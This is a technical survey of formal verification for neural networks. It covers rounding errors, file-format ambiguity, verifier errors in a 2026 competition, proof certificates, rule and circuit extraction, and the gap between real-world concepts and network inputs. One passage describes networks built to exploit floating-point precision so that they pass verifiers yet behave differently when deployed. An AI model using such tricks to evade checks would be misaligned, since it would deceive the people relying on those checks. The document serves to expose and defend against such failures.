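A verifier can report a false property as proved even when the specification is right. The verifier may have a bug, or it may model the network with exact arithmetic when the deployed network rounds its results. It may also interpret the network's file differently from the program that runs the network. A sound algorithm does not prevent these errors, because soundness is a mathematical property of the algorithm and does not cover the code or the hardware.

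### Rounding

The braking controller has no margin for error on one input, a speed of 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres. The car needs exactly 40 metres to stop at that speed, so the controller must brake. Its score for this input is exactly zero, the lowest score at which it brakes.

Suppose engineers rescale both inputs to run from −1 to 1, which is common practice. The speed becomes 1/3 and the gap becomes −1/5. The speed unit now computes 15u + 5 instead of v − 10, where u is the rescaled speed. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but a binary computer cannot store 1/3 exactly. The 16-bit format that many chips use to save memory stores it as about 0.33325, and the result then depends on how the chip does the rest of the calculation:

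| Inputs stored in | Arithmetic done in | Speed unit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact numbers | exact numbers | 10 | 0 | brake |
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 10 | 0 | brake |
| 16 bits | 32 bits | 9.9988 | −0.0024 | cruise |

With 16-bit arithmetic, a second rounding error happens to cancel the first. With 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise, the first error remains, so the car cruises. A verifier that assumes exact numbers would correctly prove that the network meets the specification in exact arithmetic, but the proof would not cover the network as it actually runs, with rounding.

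This error is equivalent to about 2 millimetres of gap. Changing the network's final constant from −20 to −19.99 would leave enough room for it. Network A for the car in the crosswind does not need this change, because c + z is zero and the limit is 1.25.

A margin like this helps only if the network does not magnify rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network could use this difference as a switch to behave well on the verifier's computer and badly in the car.

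Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of a computer's operations, and these networks misled every verifier the group tested. The group argues that verifiers bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic, and that bounding the output of the deployed network takes much more computation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already described how to construct images for which rounding makes a verifier's guarantee false. It recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using networks with quantised numbers, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

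These were deliberate attacks, so we can't infer from them how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident. They matter most when the supplier of a network has a reason to cheat.

### File formats without exact meanings

Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, so the verifier checks a translation of the trained network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, in a single sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of some other operations, the documentation refers readers to separate software packages. Two programs could both follow the documentation and compute different functions.

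Specifications have had the same problem. Roy and colleagues report that version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it. Even a small difference can change a verifier's answer. For example, a counterexample for the braking controller needs a score below zero. A verifier that treated this as "zero or below" would report a failure at speed 20 and gap 40, where the score is exactly zero and the car does brake.

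Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, but it can't supply the definitions missing from ONNX. Roy and colleagues instead list what any network format must define, including its number types and the exact function each model computes. Someone still has to write those definitions for each version of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to write them for safety-related systems, covering a subset of operations, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

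### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Under the scoring rules of VNN-COMP 2026, one error cancelled 15 correct answers. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with errors:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
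| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Act | 10 | 7 on distorted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors on record.

These counts combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. On ACAS Xu, where 47 of the properties are false, Agate lost points 46 times. It had probably recognised that the properties were false and then reported the wrong inputs. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

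NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification tasks correctly but scored −3,270 points on that benchmark. If it had given no answer to the 94 tasks it got wrong across the competition, its total score would have been about 1,866 instead of 1,725.5, which would have put it third, ahead of PyRAT.

The table probably omits some false proofs that no other tool refuted. On the small vision transformers, Act reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proving 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Act may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the competition results.

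SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited 204 of them as proofs.

### Counterexamples within a tolerance

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance. But a property with no exact counterexample may have one within that tolerance, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

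In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample earned full points if the output broke the property either exactly or within a tolerance of 0.0001, but only an exact violation counted against tools that had reported a proof.

Suppose the braking controller had been one of the tasks and a tool had returned speed 20 and gap 40 as a counterexample. The score there is 0 and a violation needs a score below 0, so the answer would fall within the tolerance. That tool would get 10 points, the same as a tool that correctly proved the specification.

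Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Without a tolerance, the organisers could reject a genuine counterexample because their own computer had rounded its output to the wrong side of the boundary, but with one they sometimes reward a false counterexample. The reference calculation is also rounded, so a different processor or software version could change the verdict in borderline cases. Fixing the version makes the results repeatable but doesn't establish the exact output.

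### Tests with known answers

The 100 networks that Edoardo Manino built from logical formulas make up the SAT ReLU benchmark. They can reveal bugs because Manino knew in advance which formulas had a solution. Each network has a single hidden layer. One encoding that uses the same number of hidden units as Manino's works as follows:

- Each variable is an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
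- Each clause has a unit that outputs 1 when the clause fails. For "a or b or not c", this unit is ReLU(c − a − b).
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.

This is not enough, because setting every input to 0.5 turns off all the clause units, whatever the formula. A second output therefore adds up ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over all the inputs, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it must be a 0/1 solution to the formula.

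SuperSimple lost points on 14 of these tasks, so even a deliberately basic verifier can go wrong.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 artificial tasks. In some of them, the designers planted a counterexample that the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find. A tool that reports the property in one of these tasks as proved is certainly wrong, even if no other tool finds the counterexample. SuperSimple's search found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. PyRAT found only 7 but made no errors. α,β-CROWN settled six more tasks than Vibecheck but ranked below it because of its one error.

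The competition did not yet use known answers to decide which results were correct, but the organisers plan to explore this. Tests with known answers can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't show that it has none, just as testing a network can't show that it is safe.

### Proof certificates

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to check a verifier's result that no counterexample exists. It extended Marabou, a verifier from the group behind Reluplex, to output a certificate for each such result. A much simpler program can then check the certificate, so users don't have to trust the verifier.

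Network A for the car in the crosswind gives a small example. Its output is c = −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and c + z must stay below 1.25. The verifier proved this by splitting on the first unit, so the certificate is a tree with two leaves. Call the outputs of the two units a and b. If the first unit is on and the specification fails, then:

- c = −a + b, from the network's weights
- a = z, because the first unit is on
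- b = 0, because z is not negative
- c + z ≥ 1.25, because the specification fails

Together these give 0 ≥ 1.25, which is impossible. If the first unit is off, then a = 0 and b = −z, which leads to the same contradiction. The proof for the lower limit of −1.25 works the same way.

For a larger network, the certificate gives a multiplier for each constraint at each leaf. When the checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers and adds the results, the variables cancel and leave a false statement. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another. The checker also confirms that the tree covers both states of every unit it splits. The checker does no division, which reduces its own rounding errors. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the sum at some leaf will not give a contradiction, and the user gets a warning.

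The original checker is a C++ program and could have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and proved the new version correct. This reliability can slow checking. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose between faster data structures and formally verified ones, or accept parts of a proof without checking them.

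### Smaller certificates and faster checks

Certificates can be very large because every case in the verifier's search needs its own leaf. Isac and colleagues note that a method that always produced short certificates would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP.

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) save space by recording only which units are on or off at each leaf. For network A, the core of such a certificate would be two entries, "first unit on" and "first unit off". The checker reads the weights from the ONNX file and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to confirm that no leaf contains a counterexample. Any verifier that splits on units can produce this kind of certificate, and the group adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to do so.

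They tested the method on 400 true properties of 16 networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per property for verification and checking combined. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker, partly because Marabou verifies more slowly. On 54 properties that Marabou had verified, the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's. Half of NeuralSAT's certificates had 36 leaves or fewer, and half of α,β-CROWN's had 180 or fewer, but the largest certificate in the tests had more than 10,000.

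The checker is only about 800 lines long, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, but the user also has to trust Gurobi. The leaves still contained hundreds of undecided units on average, so the checker relies on Gurobi for much of the reasoning. Duong and colleagues assume that Gurobi is correct and suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. Marabou's certificates are larger, but checking them takes little more than addition and multiplication. Neither kind of certificate protects against errors that arise when the verifier and the checker misinterpret the ONNX file in the same way.

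*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes certificates smaller by tracing which facts contributed to each contradiction and deleting the rest. Its best method reduced their average size by 37% to 82% and the time needed to check them by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark. The method added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

Another approach is to prove the property on a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) do this in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* by removing units with similar outputs and replacing their combined effect with an interval. Suppose two units both output between 1.9 and 2.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and −1. Their combined contribution is between 3.6 and 4.4, so the smaller network can use that interval. One part of the certificate proves that the smaller network meets the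 specification, and another proves that its possible outputs include every output of the original. If the intervals are too wide to prove the property, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much space or time it saves.

The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, although its organisers describe this as a longer-term goal.

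## Extracting rules from a network and proving they describe it

The weights of a network define its behaviour exactly, but nobody can read them. Engineers who want to know what a network has learned usually extract a summary, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. The summary is readable and often easy to check, but if it doesn't match the network's behaviour, it can hide a failure in the network.

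For example, network B for the car in the crosswind outputs c = −0.85·ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which someone might summarise as "c is about −z". Under that summary, c + z is always 0, well within the limit of 1.25. But the network departs from the summary by up to 0.15 × 9.75 = 1.4625, and it breaks the specification. If the weight of −0.85 were −0.9 instead, the largest departure would be 0.975, which is less than 1.25, so the proof about the summary would carry over to the network.

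A summary is therefore useful in a proof only if there is also a proven limit on how far the network departs from it. When the output is a decision, agreement in one direction can be enough. For example, if a decision tree brakes whenever the specification requires it, and the network brakes whenever the tree does, then the network also meets the specification.

### What 99% agreement leaves open

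Researchers have worked on rule extraction since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and lists the usual measures of quality. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer, while accuracy is the share on which the rules give the right answer. In this literature, "consistency" refers to whether rules from repeated training runs make the same predictions, not to whether rules within a set contradict each other.

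Researchers usually estimate fidelity from a sample of test inputs. Suppose that one in 10,000 inputs to a driving network shows a critical situation, such as a child running into the road. The extracted rules could misdescribe the network in every such situation and still agree with it on 99.99% of inputs.

Perfect agreement on a sample doesn't prove that the rules match the network either. After 10,000 random inputs with no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be about three in 10,000, enough to include every critical case. Showing with 95% confidence that the rules and the network disagree on fewer than 1% of critical cases requires about 300 critical cases with no disagreements. If one input in 10,000 is critical, that means drawing about 3 million ordinary inputs or finding a way to generate critical ones.

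### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents Trepan, which treats a trained network as a black box and builds a decision tree from the network and its training inputs. At each node, Trepan picks the test that best separates the network's answers. Because few training inputs reach the nodes deep in the tree, it generates more inputs that would reach them and runs the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik measured agreement between the tree and the network on test data, but the method does not prove that the two match on other inputs.

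In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) tested a simplified Trepan, without the extra inputs, on four standard tasks. The trees agreed with the networks on 94% to 98% of test cases, but in all four tasks agreement was lower on the cases that the networks got wrong. On one task, judging whether a car is acceptable to buyers, it was only 38.5% for those cases. That exact figure means little, because the percentages imply that the network made only 13 errors, of which the tree reproduced five.

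A plausible reason for this is that a tree learner picks up broad patterns, while a network's mistakes often come from quirks that affect few training examples. The tree therefore tends to give the right answer where the network is wrong, so anyone who checks the tree to find the network's faults is likely to miss them.

### Deriving rules from the units

Lal and Mithal's own method uses only the weights. It requires inputs that fall into categories, so the researchers first divided numerical inputs, such as age, into three ranges. They illustrate the method with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each category is an input that equals 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units:

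- n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
- n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network answers "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is zero or more. A tomato has exactly one colour and one size. If it is yellow, the sum inside n₁ is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so n₁ is 0 whatever the size, and n₂ is also 0. If it is red and small, both units are again 0. If it is red and medium or big, both are 1. The network therefore answers "ripe" exactly when the tomato is red and not small.

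To find such shortcuts, the program fixes one feature at a time, always in the same order, and stops as soon as the remaining features can no longer change whether the unit is on. It then combines the rules for one layer's units into rules for the next layer. Because every step is exact, the final list of rules matches the network on every combination of categories, and no sample is needed to show this.

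The lists are long even for tiny networks. Lal and Mithal used networks with hidden layers of six and three units, and counted the rules that lead to a positive answer. They also tried shorter lists, keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example:

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in exact list | Rules in short list | Agreement of short list | Agreement where the network is wrong |
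|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For nursery admissions, removing the 38 of 280 rules that no training example had triggered barely affected overall agreement with the network but nearly halved agreement on the cases the network got wrong. Lal and Mithal suggest that people can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. That may be reasonable for an overview, but the pruned list no longer describes the network faithfully, and it fails most often in the cases that matter to a verifier.

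These tasks also have so few possible inputs that a computer could quickly run the network on all of them and measure exactly how often any tree, including Trepan's, agrees with it. Deriving rules from weights would be more valuable for tasks with too many inputs to list, but the rule lists for those tasks are likely to be far longer too. The fixed order of features makes them longer still, because it often splits one natural rule into several narrower ones.

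### Rules about activation patterns

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that extracts rules about a network's hidden units instead of its inputs. The tool takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, such as "the label is 5". It runs the network on every input and records either whether each unit in one layer is on or off, or the unit's exact value. It then fits a decision tree that predicts from these records whether the property holds. Each path to a leaf whose inputs all give the same result becomes a candidate rule, such as "if units 3 and 8 are on and unit 5 is off, the label is 5".

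Prophecy first measures how well a rule holds on new data, then passes it to the verifier Marabou. In a handwritten-digit example, one rule for the digit 2 used the on/off states of units in a 32-unit layer. The rule held for all 917 training images it applied to, but failed on about one in 19 of the new images it applied to. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that no image in the range it checked would get a label from 4 to 9. It timed out on labels 0, 1 and 3.

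Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule is less informative than it sounds. It applies to the last layer, which has one unit for each digit's score. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,779, so 5 must beat those eight. Marabou only had to prove that 5 also beats 9, whose score could be as high as 2,664.

The proof also doesn't cover every image that satisfies the rule. Marabou let each pixel vary only within the range found in the training images that satisfied the rule, and it limited the layer's values in the same way. When such a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the query to the layer values of a single example, and finally to that one example, where the property is certain to hold. The range over which Prophecy has "proved" a rule can therefore differ from one rule to another.

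For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues used 288,165 training inputs to extract a rule for each advisory. The rules set limits on the values of the 50 units in the third of six hidden layers. The researchers then set up a query to prove the rule for "clear of conflict" but do not report the result.

A proved rule of this kind could split a verification problem in two. To prove that every encounter in some range leads to "clear of conflict", a verifier could show that the first three layers produce values that satisfy the rule, and that the last three layers turn any such values into "clear of conflict". Each half has at most 2^150 activation patterns, instead of 2^300 for the whole network. For both proofs to succeed, the rule must cover every value the first three layers produce for that range and exclude any value that leads to different advice.

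The first version of Prophecy, from 2019, already produced rules that its users checked with an external solver, and the new version mainly automates that step. This contradicts Wurm's claim, in a 2025 paper on checking extracted rules, that nobody had formally verified such rules before. Wurm's rules have conditions on inputs, while Prophecy's have conditions on hidden units, which might explain the claim, but the 2019 work also derived conditions on inputs. Its method started from a single input with every value fixed, then freed the values one at a time for as long as a solver confirmed that the rule still applied.

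Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 values for each of 497 images of cars and trucks, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP would classify an image correctly. CLIP correctly classified all 277 training images that satisfied one rule, but only 67.0% of the test images that satisfied it. The researchers' percentages imply that CLIP correctly classified 100 of the 149 test images overall, or 67.1%. They think the rules show potential, but satisfying this one did not make a correct classification of a test image more likely. With hundreds of times as many values per image as images, a decision tree can almost always find conditions that fit the training images by chance.

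### Deploying the tree instead of the network

If engineers deploy the extracted tree and discard the network, the two no longer need to agree. For example, the five-leaf tree for the braking controller provably meets its specification, but it agrees with the original network on only 95% of inputs when speeds and gaps are spread evenly over their ranges. The tree is safe but brakes too early. At 11 metres per second, it starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, while the network starts at 22 metres and the car needs only 12.1 metres to stop.

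*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced this approach for controllers that learn by trial and error, with a method called VIPER. A tree trained only on the network's own runs soon makes a small mistake and reaches a situation it has no examples of. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, labels the situations it reaches with the network's choices, adds these to the examples and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times and gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

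Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a variant of Atari Pong, they proved that small changes to certain game states do not change the tree's action. The tree received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen's pixels, so the embedding gap did not arise in these proofs.

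Later work has found limits to this approach. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared imitation methods with the best possible trees of a given size and found that the imitations performed worse. A small tree may be unable to represent the network's strategy but able to represent a simpler one that works well, which copying the network will not find. Replacing a network with a tree also makes each decision easy to check, but the behaviour of the whole system over time can still be hard to verify. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) showed that whether a tree-controlled system stays safe indefinitely is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer the question in every case. The paper also gave a method that verified several trees copied from networks.

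### Circuits with proved limits

Another way to summarise a network is to keep only part of it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, often explains a behaviour by a circuit, a part of the network thought to produce it. To test a circuit, researchers fix all the other units at zero or at their average values, then compare the circuit's output with the full network's on sample inputs. As with an extracted tree, agreement on a sample doesn't prove agreement on other inputs.

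Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with proofs. They give the circuit and the full network the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. Starting with the whole network, they try removing one component at a time, and leave it out only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within a set tolerance for every input in a small neighbourhood of each chosen image.

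They ran this search on four small vision networks, usually with three images per circuit, and compared the resulting circuits with those found by the same search using samples instead of proofs. The middle columns show how many of the sample-based circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhoods, as all of the proved circuits do by construction.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits within tolerance | Proved circuit: average size | Average time for proved circuit |
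|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits therefore failed to match the network on images almost identical to the ones used to find them. The sampled search took less than a second. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the main disadvantage of proving them is the extra computing time.

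The guarantees are narrow, however. In the main tests, Hadad and colleagues compared only the score for the correct label and allowed it to differ by 2, or by 5 for traffic signs, so the circuit could still choose a different label. They also tested other criteria, including one that requires the same winning label. The circuits grow quickly as the neighbourhoods widen. For handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to vary five times as much increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 components, which is nearly the whole network and therefore explains very little.

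The values assigned to the removed components also matter. Hadad and colleagues checked circuits against every combination of values that these components take over a range of inputs. Circuits that researchers had found by fixing the removed components at zero or at their averages passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time.

Removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with each term a separate component. For positive x, removing any single term changes the output, so the search stops with all three. But removing the first two together leaves x, the correct output. Hadad and colleagues prove that this failure cannot occur if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. They also give conditions that guarantee this property, which require checking the circuit over ranges of inputs and of values for the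 removed components. Even then, a completely different circuit might be smaller.

### Compact proofs

An explanation of a network can also shorten proofs about it. The two units in network A, the car's other controller, are never on together, and this fact reduced a proof from 220 boxes to two cases.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, each from a different random starting point. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which proves a lower limit on a model's accuracy. They measure the length of a proof by the computation needed to check it.

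The longest proof runs the model on every possible list. It gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Shorter proofs use the model's weights to cover many lists at once, but they generally guarantee a lower minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs depended on a better understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations brought the guaranteed minimum closer to the true accuracy.

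The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained model follows its simple method only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof can use, so the proof has to assume that they all push the answer in the worst direction. These worst-case errors add up from step to step until the guaranteed accuracy is far below the actual accuracy.

Later work has extended compact proofs to other small models. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) studies transformers that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that one layer approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, one per unit, and used this to bound the layer's output without checking every input separately.

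*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) gives compact proofs of accuracy for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so the speedup has no practical value yet. The proofs are more useful for testing explanations of how these networks work, since the researchers could not obtain any useful guarantee from earlier explanations.

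A guaranteed accuracy is still an average, so a model with a proved accuracy of 95% could fail on every critical input, just as a summary with 99% agreement could. To replace the proofs that safety requires, compact proofs would have to establish a condition for every input in a range.

### Specifications mined from a network or its data

Writing specifications is difficult, so some researchers try to extract them automatically. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, describe each class of input by an activation pattern. For the digit 0, they record which hidden units are on for at least 99% of the training images, and which are off for at least 99%. They then use a verifier to try to prove that any input with this pattern gets the label 0.

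A pattern with many conditions covers few inputs, so Geng and colleagues try dropping each condition in turn and leave it out if the proof still succeeds. In a network with 1,024 hidden units, this reduced the pattern for the digit 0 from 751 units to 480 and increased the share of test images that fit it from 71.5% to 98.8%. By comparison, the neighbourhoods that verifiers usually check around reference images contained no test images of any digit.

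However, the coverage figure doesn't guarantee the label for all of those images. Geng and colleagues accept a pattern if the verifier proves the label either for every input that fits it or only for those that also lie near a reference image.

They also illustrate the method on ACAS Xu, for one kind of head-on encounter. Proofs about the neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.2% of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region and then simplified covered 32.4%. The patterns follow the irregular shape of a decision region much better than boxes do, but about two-thirds of this region still had no proof.

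The method needs hundreds of verifier runs for each digit. A faster version tests several conditions together and needs about 30, but its patterns are larger and cover about 5% fewer images. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, using images designed to fool it. No verifier could check patterns in a network of that size.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gets its specifications from labelled data instead of a network. It fits a decision tree to the data and turns each leaf into a rule. The path to the leaf gives a range for each input, and the examples in the leaf give the expected output. It then certifies a minimum accuracy for each rule. With 50,000 examples, a rule with a measured accuracy of 97% is certified as at least 96.45% accurate, with 95% confidence.

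These certificates are much weaker than they appear. To calculate a rule's error rate, AutoSpec counts the examples that fall within the rule's range and break it, then divides by all examples, including those outside the range. A rule that covers one example in 1,000 would be certified as over 99% accurate even if it were wrong every time. The calculation also assumes that someone fixed the rule before seeing the data, but AutoSpec derives the rule and its score from the same examples.

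In one test, AutoSpec produced rules for predicting the speed of a mobile network from four earlier measurements. All the rules passed Jin and colleagues' own check of the certificates, yet 28% of the test measurements within the rules' ranges violated them. Human-written rules for the same task were wrong less often, at 10%, but covered far fewer cases. If real measurements violate a specification this often, a neural network that violates it may not be wrong.

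Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false specifications. Engineers can still use the rules to find behaviour worth investigating. When Jin and colleagues checked a small neural network against the rules, they found inputs where the earlier speeds rose steadily but the network predicted a sharp drop.

A specification mined from a network has a more basic limitation, because it records what the network does, including its faults. A tool could extract a rule about when the retrained braking network cruises, and a verifier would prove it, even though that network brakes too late. The rule becomes useful when someone compares it with the specification derived from the brakes, which exposes the fault. That comparison is easy because both are about speed and distance. A pattern of 480 hidden units can't be compared with that specification until someone works out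 how the units relate to the world outside the network.

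## Specifying concepts that are not inputs to the network

The braking controller's inputs are speed and distance, so a specification can refer to both directly. A camera-based car has to stop for pedestrians, but its network receives only pixel values. Nobody can write limits on pixel values that identify the images that contain a pedestrian, so a verifier cannot check the requirement "stop for pedestrians" as written.

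### The three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues named this difficulty the embedding gap and locate it by splitting a safety proof into three lemmas. In their scheme, ordinary code surrounds the trained network. Some of it converts real-world quantities into the network's numerical inputs and converts the output back, and the rest uses the result. Ψ is the property required of the whole system. Φ is a property of the network together with its conversions, stated in real-world terms. Ξ is a property of the network alone, stated over its raw numbers.

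| Lemma | In general | For the car in the crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any component with property Φ makes the system satisfy Ψ | If c + 2x − y stays between −1.25 and 1.25 for all permitted readings in metres, the car never leaves the road |
| 2 | Any network with property Ξ has property Φ once the conversions are added | If a matching condition holds on the rescaled readings, the condition in metres holds |
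| 3 | The trained network has property Ξ | A verifier checks the network's weights |

Lemma 1 is about software and physics, and people have decades of experience with such proofs. Daggitt and colleagues proved their version of Lemma 1 in Agda. A verifier proves Lemma 3. It has to be a separate tool because the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant like Agda had only a few hundred units.

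Lemma 2 is the hard one because neither kind of tool suits it. Verifiers can't handle arbitrary conversion code or non-numerical quantities. In a proof assistant, someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, and for an image network that could mean conditions on tens of thousands of numbers that are individually meaningless. This also makes it difficult to find a suitable Ξ in the first place.

For the car, Lemma 2 takes one line of algebra. The conversion adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, so that −4 to 4 metres becomes 0 to 1. If a and b are the rescaled readings, then x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4, which gives

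c + 2x − y = c + 16a − 8b − 4

The permitted readings, −3.25 to 3.25 metres, become 0.09375 to 0.90625. So Ξ requires c + 16a − 8b to stay between 2.75 and 5.25 whenever a and b are in that range. A road engineer could not interpret these numbers directly, but could easily convert them back to the original units.

### What Vehicle automates

The Vehicle language does this algebra automatically. An engineer writes Φ in metres, along with the rescaling function. The compiler then eliminates the variables in metres and produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each limit. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

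The tool also translates the same text into a training objective, which measures how badly a network violates the property, and into an Agda statement for the proof about the whole system. Training with the objective makes a network more likely to satisfy the property but does not guarantee it. Without such a tool, engineers have to write the specification separately for each program and trust that the versions agree.

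Agda accepts Vehicle's verification result without checking it. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file with the result, so if someone retrains the network, the old proof stops working. Daggitt and colleagues also proved that the compiler translates specifications correctly for training and for verification, but not for the export to Agda. They would like to replace the fingerprint with a proof certificate that Agda can check.

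Vehicle makes specifications easier to write and read, but it can't verify any property that Marabou can't. Daggitt and colleagues say Vehicle isn't easy to apply to vision or language, where correctness has no clear definition.

Small gaps appear even with simple inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no answer encoded as 0 or 1. A specification could allow only those two values, but every such choice makes verification much slower, so people usually allow everything from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, an answer nobody can give. This only causes false alarms, which an engineer can recognise.

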